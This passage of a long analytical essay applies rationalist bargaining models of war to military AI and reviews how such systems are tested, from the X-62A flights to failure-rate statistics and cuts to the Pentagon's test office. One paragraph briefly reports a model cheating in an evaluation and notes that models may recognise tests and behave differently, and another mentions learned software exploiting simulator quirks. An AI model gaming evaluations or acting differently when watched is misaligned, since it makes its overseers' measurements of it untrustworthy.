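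Slantchev and Tarar reply in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* that these assumptions let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. To show how odd this is, they modify a crisis model so that a state satisfied with the status quo can reopen talks whenever its opponent decides on war. War then never happens, but the satisfied state also concedes nothing, because its opponent can never carry out the threat to fight.

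In their own account, war comes from a gamble. One government doesn't know whether its opponent is strong or weak. It can make a generous offer that even a strong opponent would accept, or a mean one that only a weak opponent would accept. It gambles on the mean offer unless it thinks the opponent is probably strong, and the threshold is

(difference in the opponent's chances) ÷ (that difference + both sides' costs)

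If a strong opponent would win a war with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and war costs each side 0.1, a government will make the low offer when it puts the probability of a strong opponent below 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. A government that estimates 50% will therefore make that offer, and war will follow if the opponent is strong.

Fey and Ramsay objected that such a government learns its mistake as soon as the opponent refuses its offer, so it no longer wants to fight when the war begins. Slantchev and Tarar answer with an example in which the opponent's chance of winning may be a quarter, a half or three-quarters. A government that thinks these equally likely starts with an offer that only the weakest opponent would accept. After a refusal it would raise the offer, but only enough to satisfy the middle one, so it is still too optimistic if the opponent is the strongest.

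Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, replied that where either side can start a war alone, war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism need not lead to war. The disagreement is partly about what "optimistic" means. Slantchev and Tarar call an informed state optimistic when it is strong, even though its estimate is correct. In the example with the 60% threshold, the government that thinks strength and weakness equally likely puts its opponent's chance of winning at 0.55 on average, while the strong opponent knows it to be 0.7. They differ by only 0.15, so a deal exists that both would accept, but they can still fight because the uninformed side hopes for a better one. The percentages in the table could therefore be too low as well as too high.

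AI also makes it harder to learn from a rival's stance. Alice can learn from Bob's willingness to play because he has seen his die. If she thought he had only read the manufacturer's brochure, she would ignore his willingness. An American general who sees China stand firm with a new drone fleet may conclude that China's leaders have information he lacks, or that they have believed their own contractors. The harder it is for any owner to know how well its AI works, the more reasonable it is for a rival to dismiss the owner's confidence, and with it the warning that might have led to a settlement.

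### When the owner does not know either

In Fearon's explanation, the two sides' estimates differ because each has private information. A state that doesn't know how well its own weapons will work has less private information.

Suppose a state has bought an AI-guided drone fleet. It would win a war with probability 0.7 if the fleet works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Its rival thinks the fleet is equally likely to work or fail, and can make one offer. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

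If the owner knows how good its drones are, it will accept 0.3 when they are bad but no less than 0.6 when they are good. The rival can ensure peace by offering 0.6, which leaves it with 0.4. If it offers 0.3, half the time the owner accepts and the rival keeps 0.7, and half the time there is a war worth 0.2 to the rival. That averages 0.45, so the rival offers 0.3 and the chance of war is one in two.

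Now suppose the owner doesn't know either. Both governments put the owner's chance of winning at 0.55. The owner will accept a share of 0.45, the rival is glad to offer it, and there is no war. The drones' performance is as uncertain as before, but both sides now share the same uncertainty.

A secret trial puts the owner somewhere between these cases. Suppose the rival knows how reliable the trial is but not what it found.

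| What the owner knows about its drones | Owner's estimate of its chances | Rival's best offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0% |
| Result of a trial that is right 80% of the time | 0.46 or 0.64 | 0.54 | 0% |
| Result of a trial that is right 90% of the time | 0.43 or 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Everything | 0.40 or 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% |

In this example, a more accurate trial makes war more likely if the owner keeps the result to itself. The less accurate trial does no harm because its results change the owner's estimate too little to make a gamble worthwhile. Analysts usually recommend better testing of military AI to prevent miscalculation. It would do that if both governments believed the results, but the case for testing is weaker when only one government has them.

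All this assumes that both sides give the same odds that the fleet works. Fearon cites John Harsanyi's result that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. He allows that analysts in different countries may fail to do so because the world is complicated, but he treats this as bounded rationality, which falls outside his strictly rationalist account. With military AI, bounded rationality may be the more important source of disagreement. A military that has watched a hundred successful demonstrations may be 90% sure that its fleet works, while a rival that has read about how such systems fail may put the figure at 10%. The owner then estimates its own chance of winning at 0.67, the rival puts the owner's chance at 0.43, and no deal is left that both would prefer to war. This can happen even if neither side has private information, because the evidence is too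 poor to support either estimate.

False confidence is therefore more dangerous than ignorance. A general staff that admitted it did not know how its drones would perform would be fairly safe to negotiate with, but it is less clear that general staffs admit this after spending money on the drones.

Opacity also undermines signalling, the usual remedy for private information. According to Fearon, a signal is informative only if it involves enough risk or sacrifice that a weaker state might not want to send it. Rivals discount verbal warnings because a weak state can easily make them too. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia, but the German state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed little in Berlin. Mobilising troops or staking a government's reputation is more convincing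 because a weak state would hesitate to do it. But a state that can't tell whether its AI works will deploy it just as readily whether it works or not. Its rival may learn how determined the government is, but not whether the drones work.

### Hiding software, and whether anyone can count it

States that do know their strength often have good reasons to hide it. Fearon's example is Japan in 1904, whose army gave itself an even chance of beating Russia, while Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win. If that meant 90%, the two estimates of Japan's chances were 40 percentage points apart. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. It would have accepted a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining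 how it planned to win.

Software can make this problem worse. A navy still has its battleship after showing it to a rival, but an army that proves its software works may lose the advantage it demonstrated. For example, if the army proves that its target-recognition model can find camouflaged launchers, the rival learns which camouflage to change.

States can also gain in negotiations by hiding their arms. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes a model by Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) in which states choose whether to disclose their arms. They prefer secrecy because it brings better bargains, even when it raises the risk of war.

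Cyber operations are especially hard to disclose during bargaining. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. The enemy then knows more about that government's strength than the government does. If the enemy revealed this to win a concession, the victim would fix the vulnerability, so the enemy stays quiet and the victim keeps bargaining as if it were stronger than it is.

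A commentary in AI Frontiers agrees with Rendall and colleagues that AI is harder to measure than earlier weapons. Analysts understand the physics of ships, tanks and nuclear weapons, and can count and compare them. The commentary argues that outsiders can estimate a rival's data-centre capacity, but that experts dispute whether anyone can measure AI models accurately, and that even an accurate score would not show how a model would perform in battle.

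The second half of the contrast is sound, but the first half understates how hard earlier weapons were to assess. Nobody could tell much from a count of tanks in 1939 about how they would perform at Sedan, and during the missile gap of the 1950s Washington did not even know how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In October 1957 Khrushchev announced that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, when Washington learned that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

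Still, the method that corrected that mistake may not work for AI. A photograph of an empty launch site shows that there are no missiles there, without revealing how to build or defeat one. A model's capabilities can't be photographed. An inspector who tested a model thoroughly enough to be sure of them would also learn its weaknesses, and a state that handed over a copy for inspection would have given the weapon away.

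The risk of war also depends on how much difference the weapon would make. Being unable to count a weapon would do no harm if the weapon made little difference. AI Frontiers notes that Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912 and still considered itself in the contest, whereas leaders today seem to equate falling behind in AI with total defeat. If they believe this, a mean offer becomes a more attractive gamble. Suppose the drone fleet gives its owner a 0.8 chance of winning if it works and 0.2 if it doesn't, with costs as before. The rival then makes the mean offer unless it is at least 75% sure that the fleet works, up from 60% in the earlier example.

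### Preventive war and a lead that may not last

Governments can also go to war when they agree completely about who is stronger. Powell (2006) suggests that commitment problems, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain, may help explain war where explanations based on information fall short. Preventive war is the main example in Fearon's article.

Suppose a disputed oilfield yields 1 unit of value a year. Both governments value each year's yield at 90% of the previous year's, so owning the oilfield forever is worth 10 units. Each side would lose 1 unit in a war, whoever wins (a tenth of the oilfield's value, as before). B would win a war today with probability 0.6, but A is about to deploy an AI system that will cut that probability to 0.3 from next year.

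If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A can offer it at most this year's entire yield, which is 1. From next year, A will be stronger and will leave B only what B could get by fighting, 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, which is worth 1.8 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.8, so B attacks.

Both would have preferred a treaty that gave B 0.6 of the oil every year. B would get 6 instead of 5, and A would get 4 instead of the 3 it can expect from a war now. But nothing would stop A from tearing up the treaty a year later. B does not even have to fear an invasion. As Fearon puts it, the declining state attacks because of the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. In his notation, war follows when

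δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)²

where p1 and p2 are A's chances now and later, and δ is the weight on next year, here 0.9. The left side comes to 0.23 and the right side to 0.01. Even a rise in A's chance from 0.40 to 0.46 would be enough, because A can make up for the future with only one year's oil.

B makes no miscalculation as long as its forecast is right. But if B believes the AI system will raise A's chance to 0.7 when it would really raise it to 0.45, B fights a war that it would not have chosen had it known the truth. With a new weapon, B has to forecast the effect of something that A hasn't finished building and that may be hard to judge even when it is finished.

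Software might shorten the lead, and that can make things better or worse. If B matches the new system after one year, A's chance of winning is 0.4 now, 0.7 next year and 0.4 again after that. Fighting next year would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to A. If A kept the peace, it could take that year's whole yield, worth 1, before the old balance returned. Because A sets the terms in this model, it could then keep half the oil, which would be worth 5 at that point, or 4.5 a year earlier. Peace would therefore bring A 5.5 in all, so A fights while it has the lead. B can foresee this and does better to attack at once, just as it did when A's lead was permanent.

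The calculation assumes that A can win its war within the year. If the war would outlast the lead, and A's overall chance of winning were only 0.46, A would get 3.6 from fighting and would keep the peace. B would also do slightly better by waiting. A brief lead is thus dangerous mainly when the state that holds it believes it can win quickly. O'Hanlon's warning about theories of easy victory matters most here, because a short diffusion lag makes that belief more important to the decision to fight.

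Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe (2016) in which a strong state has imperfect intelligence about a rival's arms programme. In the model, the estimated time until the programme is complete predicts preventive war better than the programme's existence does. For AI this time may be very hard to estimate, because a rival can update its system without building a new factory or running a detectable test. A government may not learn that its rival had the lead until it is too late to act. This uncertainty could frighten a government into attacking early, and it could also leave its planners with no date to plan for.

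Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether AI would bring a usable lead at all. Some fear that a very advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers and so neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence's attempts to do this. Others think espionage would soon erase any advantage. But even unjustified fears of a first strike can make states quick to attack, as Mueller warned.

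In Fearon's model, an advantage to striking first narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. If A wins with probability 0.55 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, and war costs each side 0.1, a settlement must give A a share between 0.45 and 0.55 to keep both from attacking. That range is half as wide as it would be without a first-strike advantage. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 would then rule out a deal in 24% of disputes instead of 8%. If the first strike were worth 0.2 or more, no settlement would hold. Fearon doubts that this happens often, since rivals usually live in peace for years with the same weapons, but he thinks a narrower range makes other problems harder to solve. According to AI Frontiers, many people now believe that AI rewards whoever attacks first, much as Europeans before 1914 believed that railways and fast-firing artillery did.

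Fearon also describes a kind of offensive advantage that could make war less likely. If a technology makes total victory and total defeat more common and stalemate rarer, states that care mainly about survival may find war too risky. Drones that all run the same software might be such a technology, because a single fault could disable an army's whole fleet.

### A race to deploy something dangerous

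Emery-Xu and colleagues ask how information affects a race for a powerful but unsafe technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. They leave out bargaining, and they doubt that states could share the prize of such a race the way they can share territory.

Each of two states starts with a research capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety, which reduces its speed by the same amount. The faster state is more likely to win, though not certain to. The winner deploys the technology, which works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η (eta) measures enmity. At η = 1, a state regards its rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

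Another number, m, measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that leads by 0.1 in performance wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and over 99% when m is 50.

The model has three cases. With no information, neither state knows even its own capability. With private information, each knows its own but not its rival's. With public information, each knows both capabilities. In the private case, the weaker states take the biggest risks because they suspect they are behind. In the public case, risk-taking depends on the size of the gap. Two states that see they are closely matched both have a strong reason to cut corners, while a state that sees it is hopelessly behind has little reason to.

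When m is extremely large, the leader's safety level in the public case is its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. With η at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses complete safety. A leader that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, and one that is only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

Public information is therefore safer than private information unless small leads are decisive. In the plotted case, where η is 0.9, the order flips when m is about 6, at which point a performance lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Having no information is always at least as safe as having private information, because a state that discovers its own strength is tempted to act on it. This agrees with the drone example, in which less harm results when neither side is informed than when only one is.

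The historical evidence for the model is suggestive at best, with one case for each combination of gap and information. The missile race was private, with a large apparent gap, and it was dangerous. After Sputnik, the space race was public and close, and it was hurried. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race. States that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty could see how far behind they were and mostly stayed out. Each case has other explanations, and nobody measured how much risk the states took.

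The model is also about technological disaster, not war. No state in it threatens, attacks or makes an offer, so its results don't give the odds of miscalculation. It bears on war indirectly, because a state that skimps on safety to win a race may field an AI system that it has barely tested, and that system could open fire in a crisis when no leader wanted it to. In a version where the loser's technology can also cause a disaster, which is closer to two armies that both field AI, states spend less on safety and the danger rises.

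### Ambiguity, belief and the price of fighting

The gamble on a stingy offer supports Sarah Kreps's view that ambiguity is the danger, since it happens only because one side is uninformed. But ambiguity that both sides share and admit to is much less dangerous than she suggests, and clarity has its own risks. In the oilfield example, everyone has full information, and B attacks because of what it sees. Openness also makes a race more reckless when the rivals are close and think a small lead is decisive.

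Mueller's claim that beliefs about AI matter more than the facts fits the models better. Every decision in these models depends on an estimate or a forecast, and two governments with the same wrong estimate can stay at peace indefinitely. The facts start to matter when something tests the estimates. This makes his view less gloomy than it may sound, because beliefs are easier to change than a technology, provided that somebody can produce evidence both governments trust.

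Burdette and colleagues argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025 that AI will probably not cause the next big war. The arithmetic supports one argument for this view, which is that big wars bring heavy losses. If each side's losses in a war between nuclear powers equal 0.4 of what is at stake, which is surely too low for most disputes, their estimates must differ by more than 0.8 before no deal is acceptable to both. Even if the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of 0.20, that happens in about 0.2% of disputes. The argument is much weaker for a limited clash between uncrewed ships or aircraft. If leaders expect each side's losses to be only 0.05 of what is at stake, the same errors leave them without a deal 36% of the time.

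## Test evidence: what simulations and trials reveal about an AI system

Rival governments settle more easily when their estimates of each other's forces are roughly accurate, or at least wrong in the same way. In peacetime, tests are the best way to improve those estimates. Engineers usually start in simulation, where a crash damages nothing. They then connect the software to the real computers and controls on the ground, where they may find signals arriving late or processors overheating. Next they run trials on a range, with instruments recording how the system behaves and someone ready to intervene. Finally, ordinary crews use the system in an exercise against soldiers who play the enemy. Each stage is closer to war than the last but costs more, so the most realistic tests are run least often.

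### When the simulator is wrong

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes what can go wrong between simulation and flight. Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and earns rewards for success, to train software to steer an aircraft into the path of another. The first real flights were difficult. The controller may not have suited the real aircraft, or the aircraft may not have perceived its target well enough.

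The researchers replaced the physical target with a virtual one. In six engagements with a stationary virtual target, the aircraft flew much as it had in simulation, including heavy rudder oscillation, and the researchers concluded that the controller itself had transferred successfully. They also flew eight engagements against a moving virtual target.

In earlier flights, the controller received only 10 to 20 updates a second, although it had trained on 40 to 50. An aircraft flying at 30 metres a second covers less than a metre between updates at the training rate, but up to three metres at the slower rate. This is both a simulation-to-reality gap and a distribution shift, because the flight data differed from the training data. Engineers can fix such a mismatch once they notice it.

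The simulator could also have misled someone planning tactics. In simulation, the interceptor did best when it approached from behind, but in real flight other approaches did not necessarily do worse. A few real flights raised this doubt, which no amount of further simulation would have done. In war, the enemy makes the problem worse by looking for the conditions that the software handles worst.

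### From simulated dogfights to a real F-16

The best-known American tests of a military AI began as a computer contest. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 and chose dogfighting as the test problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a paper on one of the entries, explains that pilots must master these close-range manoeuvres before they can advance to more complicated missions.

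Eight teams, from the giant Lockheed Martin to the small contractor Heron Systems, competed in DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, according to DARPA (2020). Some wrote rules by hand and others relied entirely on machine learning. In the first round, each team's software flew a simulated F-16 against five programs from Johns Hopkins University. Heron's software won the contest and beat a US Air Force pilot 5–0 on 20 August, according to Host in *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*.

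Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes several ways the simulation differed from a real dogfight. The AI had perfect information about both aircraft. The pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and felt none of the forces of a hard turn. An aircraft scored damage by holding its opponent inside a cone 3,000 feet long and one degree wide, rather than by firing a gun. Neither side had to keep the safe distance that training rules require.

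Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune (2020) that pilots "never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone". He also called simulation "doomed to succeed", according to The Next Web (2020), and warned that the AI might have been exploiting a "weird digital artifact". A program that learns by trial and error will use any quirk in the simulated physics that helps it win, even if real air doesn't behave that way.

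DARPA skipped a planned round of tests on smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more, and went straight to the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA. In December 2022, programs from four developers flew it over several days against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons, with a safety pilot on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

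In September 2023 the X-62A flew for two weeks against a human-piloted F-16. It began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, it takes just over a second to cover 2,000 feet. Two pilots in the cockpit monitored the aircraft and switched between AI programs, but they never had to take over, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024).

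The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the jet was in the air.

Hefron and James Valpiani, who then commanded the Air Force Test Pilot School, declined to say how often the AI had beaten the human. Hefron said the purpose was to show that they could test such software safely. The public evidence from 2023 therefore concerns safe flying near another jet, and a foreign air staff can only guess whether the AI would win a fight.

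*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024 as it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. His willingness to risk his life was a more convincing sign of confidence than a press release, but only of confidence in the aircraft's safety.

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a year later the X-62A still used no real-world sensors, had not operated in contested environments or against uncooperative opponents, and had flown only air-to-air missions.

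In April 2026, the Air Force addressed the lack of sensors in earlier tests, which had used simulated target data. An infrared pod on the X-62A tracked a real T-38 jet and passed the data to an AI program, which steered the aircraft into position to intercept. The aircraft made 27 intercepts across eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). Lockheed Martin, which made both the pod and the AI program, took three months to integrate the software and test it on the ground, according to its *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

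In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI program was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays on board and can take control with a switch. DARPA next wants to test several aircraft together against opponents too far away to see. Valpiani, by then a manager at DARPA, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the "extreme fog and friction" of war and how far people could trust it there.

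### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time anyone uses it, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester with a clean record can ask how high p would have to be for such a record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

That value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The table applies the exact formula to the air-combat results. For very short records, this formula gives a smaller upper bound than 3/n. The table counts every trial as a success, but the Air Force and Lockheed announced only the number of intercepts completed, so some attempts may have failed.

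| Trials | Number | Highest failure rate the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated dogfights against the pilot, 2020 | 5 | 45% |
| X-62A intercept flights, April 2026 | 8 | 31% |
| X-62A flights, December 2022 to September 2023 | 21 | 13% |
| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | 27 | 11% |
| Clean record needed for 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1% |
| Clean record needed for 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.1% |

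The table counts a lost fight as a failure in 2020, a safety takeover in 2022–23 and a missed intercept in 2026. The April tests appear twice, counted by intercept and by flight, because intercepts on the same flight share the same weather, target and software. The eight flights may be a fairer count than the 27 intercepts, since a cloud bank that spoiled one intercept would probably have spoiled the next.

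Even a good system can fail to produce the necessary record. A system with a true failure rate of one in 2,000 uses has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in all, with no second failure, to make the same claim. Flying the X-62A 3,000 times would take more than a century at the 2022–23 pace and about 31 years at the April 2026 pace.

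The calculation also holds only if the trials resemble the war. Three thousand flights without a failure over the Mojave Desert in good weather would be weak evidence of how the system would perform in fog over the Taiwan Strait, and no one would have tried to fool its sensors.

Whether one failure in 1,000 is acceptable is a separate decision. That rate might be acceptable for a drone that photographs roads but not for a missile-warning system. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that governments have not settled how much risk from AI is tolerable, and that AI companies have set their own standards in the absence of official ones. They want military AI to meet the thresholds that engineers already apply to other safety-critical systems. They also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably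 than people do.

### What an update does to the evidence

The team kept changing the software and switching between programs during the 21 flights of 2022–23, so the 13% bound on the failure rate doesn't apply to any single version. If the last version flew only once, that one flight without a failure is consistent with a failure rate of up to 95%.

Not every update throws the evidence away. If engineers change the colour of a warning light, they can usually trace the code and show that nothing else depends on it. They cannot do this after retraining a neural network, but they can measure how often the old and new versions disagree:

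new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases where the two versions differ

Suppose a target-recognition model had a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and an updated version gives a different answer for one picture in 100. Some of the changed answers may be improvements, but until someone checks them, the updated version's failure rate could be as high as 1.1%. The comparison takes little human work because engineers can run both versions on millions of unlabelled pictures and have people examine only those where the answers differ.

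This is a form of regression testing, in which engineers rerun old tests on new software to see whether anything that used to work has broken. If the updated model again classifies 3,000 representative pictures without an error, the 0.1% bound applies again, provided nobody used those pictures to train or adjust the new version. The bound covers only the conditions in the pictures. If the enemy has changed its camouflage since they were taken, both versions may fail on the new pattern in the same way.

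Software that flies dogfights is harder to retest than software that analyzes pictures. If the new version turns left where the old one turned right, the recording of the opponent is useless from that moment, because the opponent would have reacted differently. The team needs either another flight or a simulator that models the opponent well.

Engineers can keep more of their safety evidence when they update an AI system if the part that learns is separate from the part that prevents accidents. The X-62A has a safety system that can disengage the AI, and an official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this let the team revise its programs and fly them again within hours without airworthiness problems. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of related software, which modifies commands that would take the aircraft past its safety limits. The software completed all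 14 test points in a week of flights, including some in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Because this kind of software stays the same when the AI program changes, most of the evidence about it should still apply after an update. Armies at war update their systems often, though, and evidence about whether the AI can win a fight would not carry over in the same way.

### One model, two scores

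General-purpose models are even harder to sum up in one number. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs a set of unfamiliar puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory-management features. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but a buyer who plans to use OpenAI's features may care more about the higher one.

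In June 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measured the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

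Neither test was military, but a defence ministry would have the same problem with a planning assistant built on such a model. Its performance would depend on the data feeds and tools the ministry connected to it, and a rival would not know what those were. Two governments could read about the same model and form very different estimates of it, one from the 62.7% figure and the other from the 99.9% figure, even though both are genuine.

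In the 1980s, a treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recall this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and point out that no measurement of an AI system would yet persuade experts on every side in this way.

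### The testers

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems. Since then the Pentagon has shrunk the office that independently checks its new weapons.

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed tests. The director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. He ordered the office's staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

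The size of the cut depends on the starting point. The office had 82 civilians at work, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), while Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts as 126. The breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The air-warfare team went from 14 posts to four, then rose to six.

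The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found several reasons, including finished tests, cancelled programmes and the office's decisions that some programmes no longer needed oversight. Of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route to the field, the office oversaw 15 in February 2026. Its staff told GAO that the armed services might use such routes to avoid legally required tests. They also reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming, a likely way for an enemy to attack an AI system. They lost access to a contractor's central store of test data for about two months.

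GAO warned that weapons could reach the troops with undocumented shortfalls, but did not identify a case of this. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Soldiers who wait years for a fully tested weapon are also in danger, and some faults appear only in use. But the case for fielding weapons early is stronger for a cheap reconnaissance drone than for a system whose first serious mistake could be firing on a nuclear power.

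Congress tried to protect the office in its defence act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that the Pentagon was not doing this. According to their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), the Pentagon had given no justification for the reorganisation as of May.

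They also objected that the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its public website. An official said foreign adversaries might use AI to compile detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Critics called the removal another attempt to escape scrutiny.

The official's worry is reasonable, but withdrawing the reports has a drawback that the Pentagon may not have considered. Rivals have some reason to believe an independent office that publishes the faults of its own side's weapons, and they have few other sources they can trust. Keeping the findings secret turns them into private information, which is the dangerous case in the bargaining models. Less testing, by contrast, leaves the Pentagon with less to hide, though its generals may be no less confident.

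### The case for simulation

Planners in the 1930s, who had only a few old raids to go on, would have welcomed even a flawed simulator, as would the RAF before the Butt Report. One of Heron's engineers said in an interview quoted by Futurism that the company's winning program had been through more than 4 billion simulations, or about 12 years of flight time. That is less than a tenth of a second per simulation, so these must be steps within fights, not whole fights. Still, if a dogfight lasts two minutes, 12 years is enough for about three million of them.

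Those fights were training, in which the program kept changing and often lost. But a developer could run the same number of fights with the finished version, which would reveal a lot. Software that flies into the ground from one starting position in 100,000 would probably do so about 30 times in three million fights. Developers can also vary the simulated weather, the opponent's tactics and the quality of the sensor data, and repeat every test after each update. Simulation could even have revealed the Patriot's clock fault if someone had thought to run the simulated system for long enough.

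A simulation cannot expose an AI system's mistake if the simulator contains the same mistake. If its designers have misunderstood how an infrared sensor behaves in smoke, an AI trained in the simulator will learn their error and pass the test because of it. Simulation also cannot show how the AI will respond to enemy tactics that nobody on the design team has imagined.

The strongest reply is that real flights can check the simulator, which can then be used to estimate failure rates. The official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory described the X-62A's role similarly. This works only up to a point, because a system can fail in war either because it fails even in simulation or because reality differs from the simulation in a way that matters. Three million simulated fights without a failure would limit the probability of the first kind of failure to about one in a million. Only real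 trials can measure the probability of the second, which could still be as high as 13% after 21 flights without a failure, and more computing power would not reduce it.

So a government with good simulators should know much more about how its AI performs under familiar conditions than an air staff knew about its bombers in 1938, and gross errors of that kind should be rarer. The enemy's actions are about as uncertain as they were then. The volume of simulated evidence could make that uncertainty easier to forget, since three million simulated victories look more impressive in a briefing than 21 flights.

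### A strike that nobody can rehearse

This problem is worst for the use of AI that people fear most, a surprise attack that destroys all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon contrasts such an attack with running a national air-traffic system, where software handles similar flights every day, so operators can learn from the results. A disarming strike would happen once, against one particular enemy, and would depend on thousands of uncertain steps.

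Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 launchers and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 90% would require a chance of about 99.9% against each launcher. Demonstrating that level of reliability would take 3,000 trials without a failure, against launchers that move and hide as the real ones would. Navies can practise following a rival's submarines and missile crews can practise firing, but nobody can practise the whole attack at once against the real opponent, which may also have decoys and weapons it has never revealed.

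Fearon accepts that AI might improve planners' models. But without real cases to check the forecasts against, he thinks it would be very hard to tell whether they had become better or highly misleading. He adds that hacking makes any complex operation harder to trust, because commanders may not know whether the enemy has penetrated their systems, or whether a malfunction is sabotage or their own fault. He suggests that if both sides worry about this, it could make war slightly less likely.

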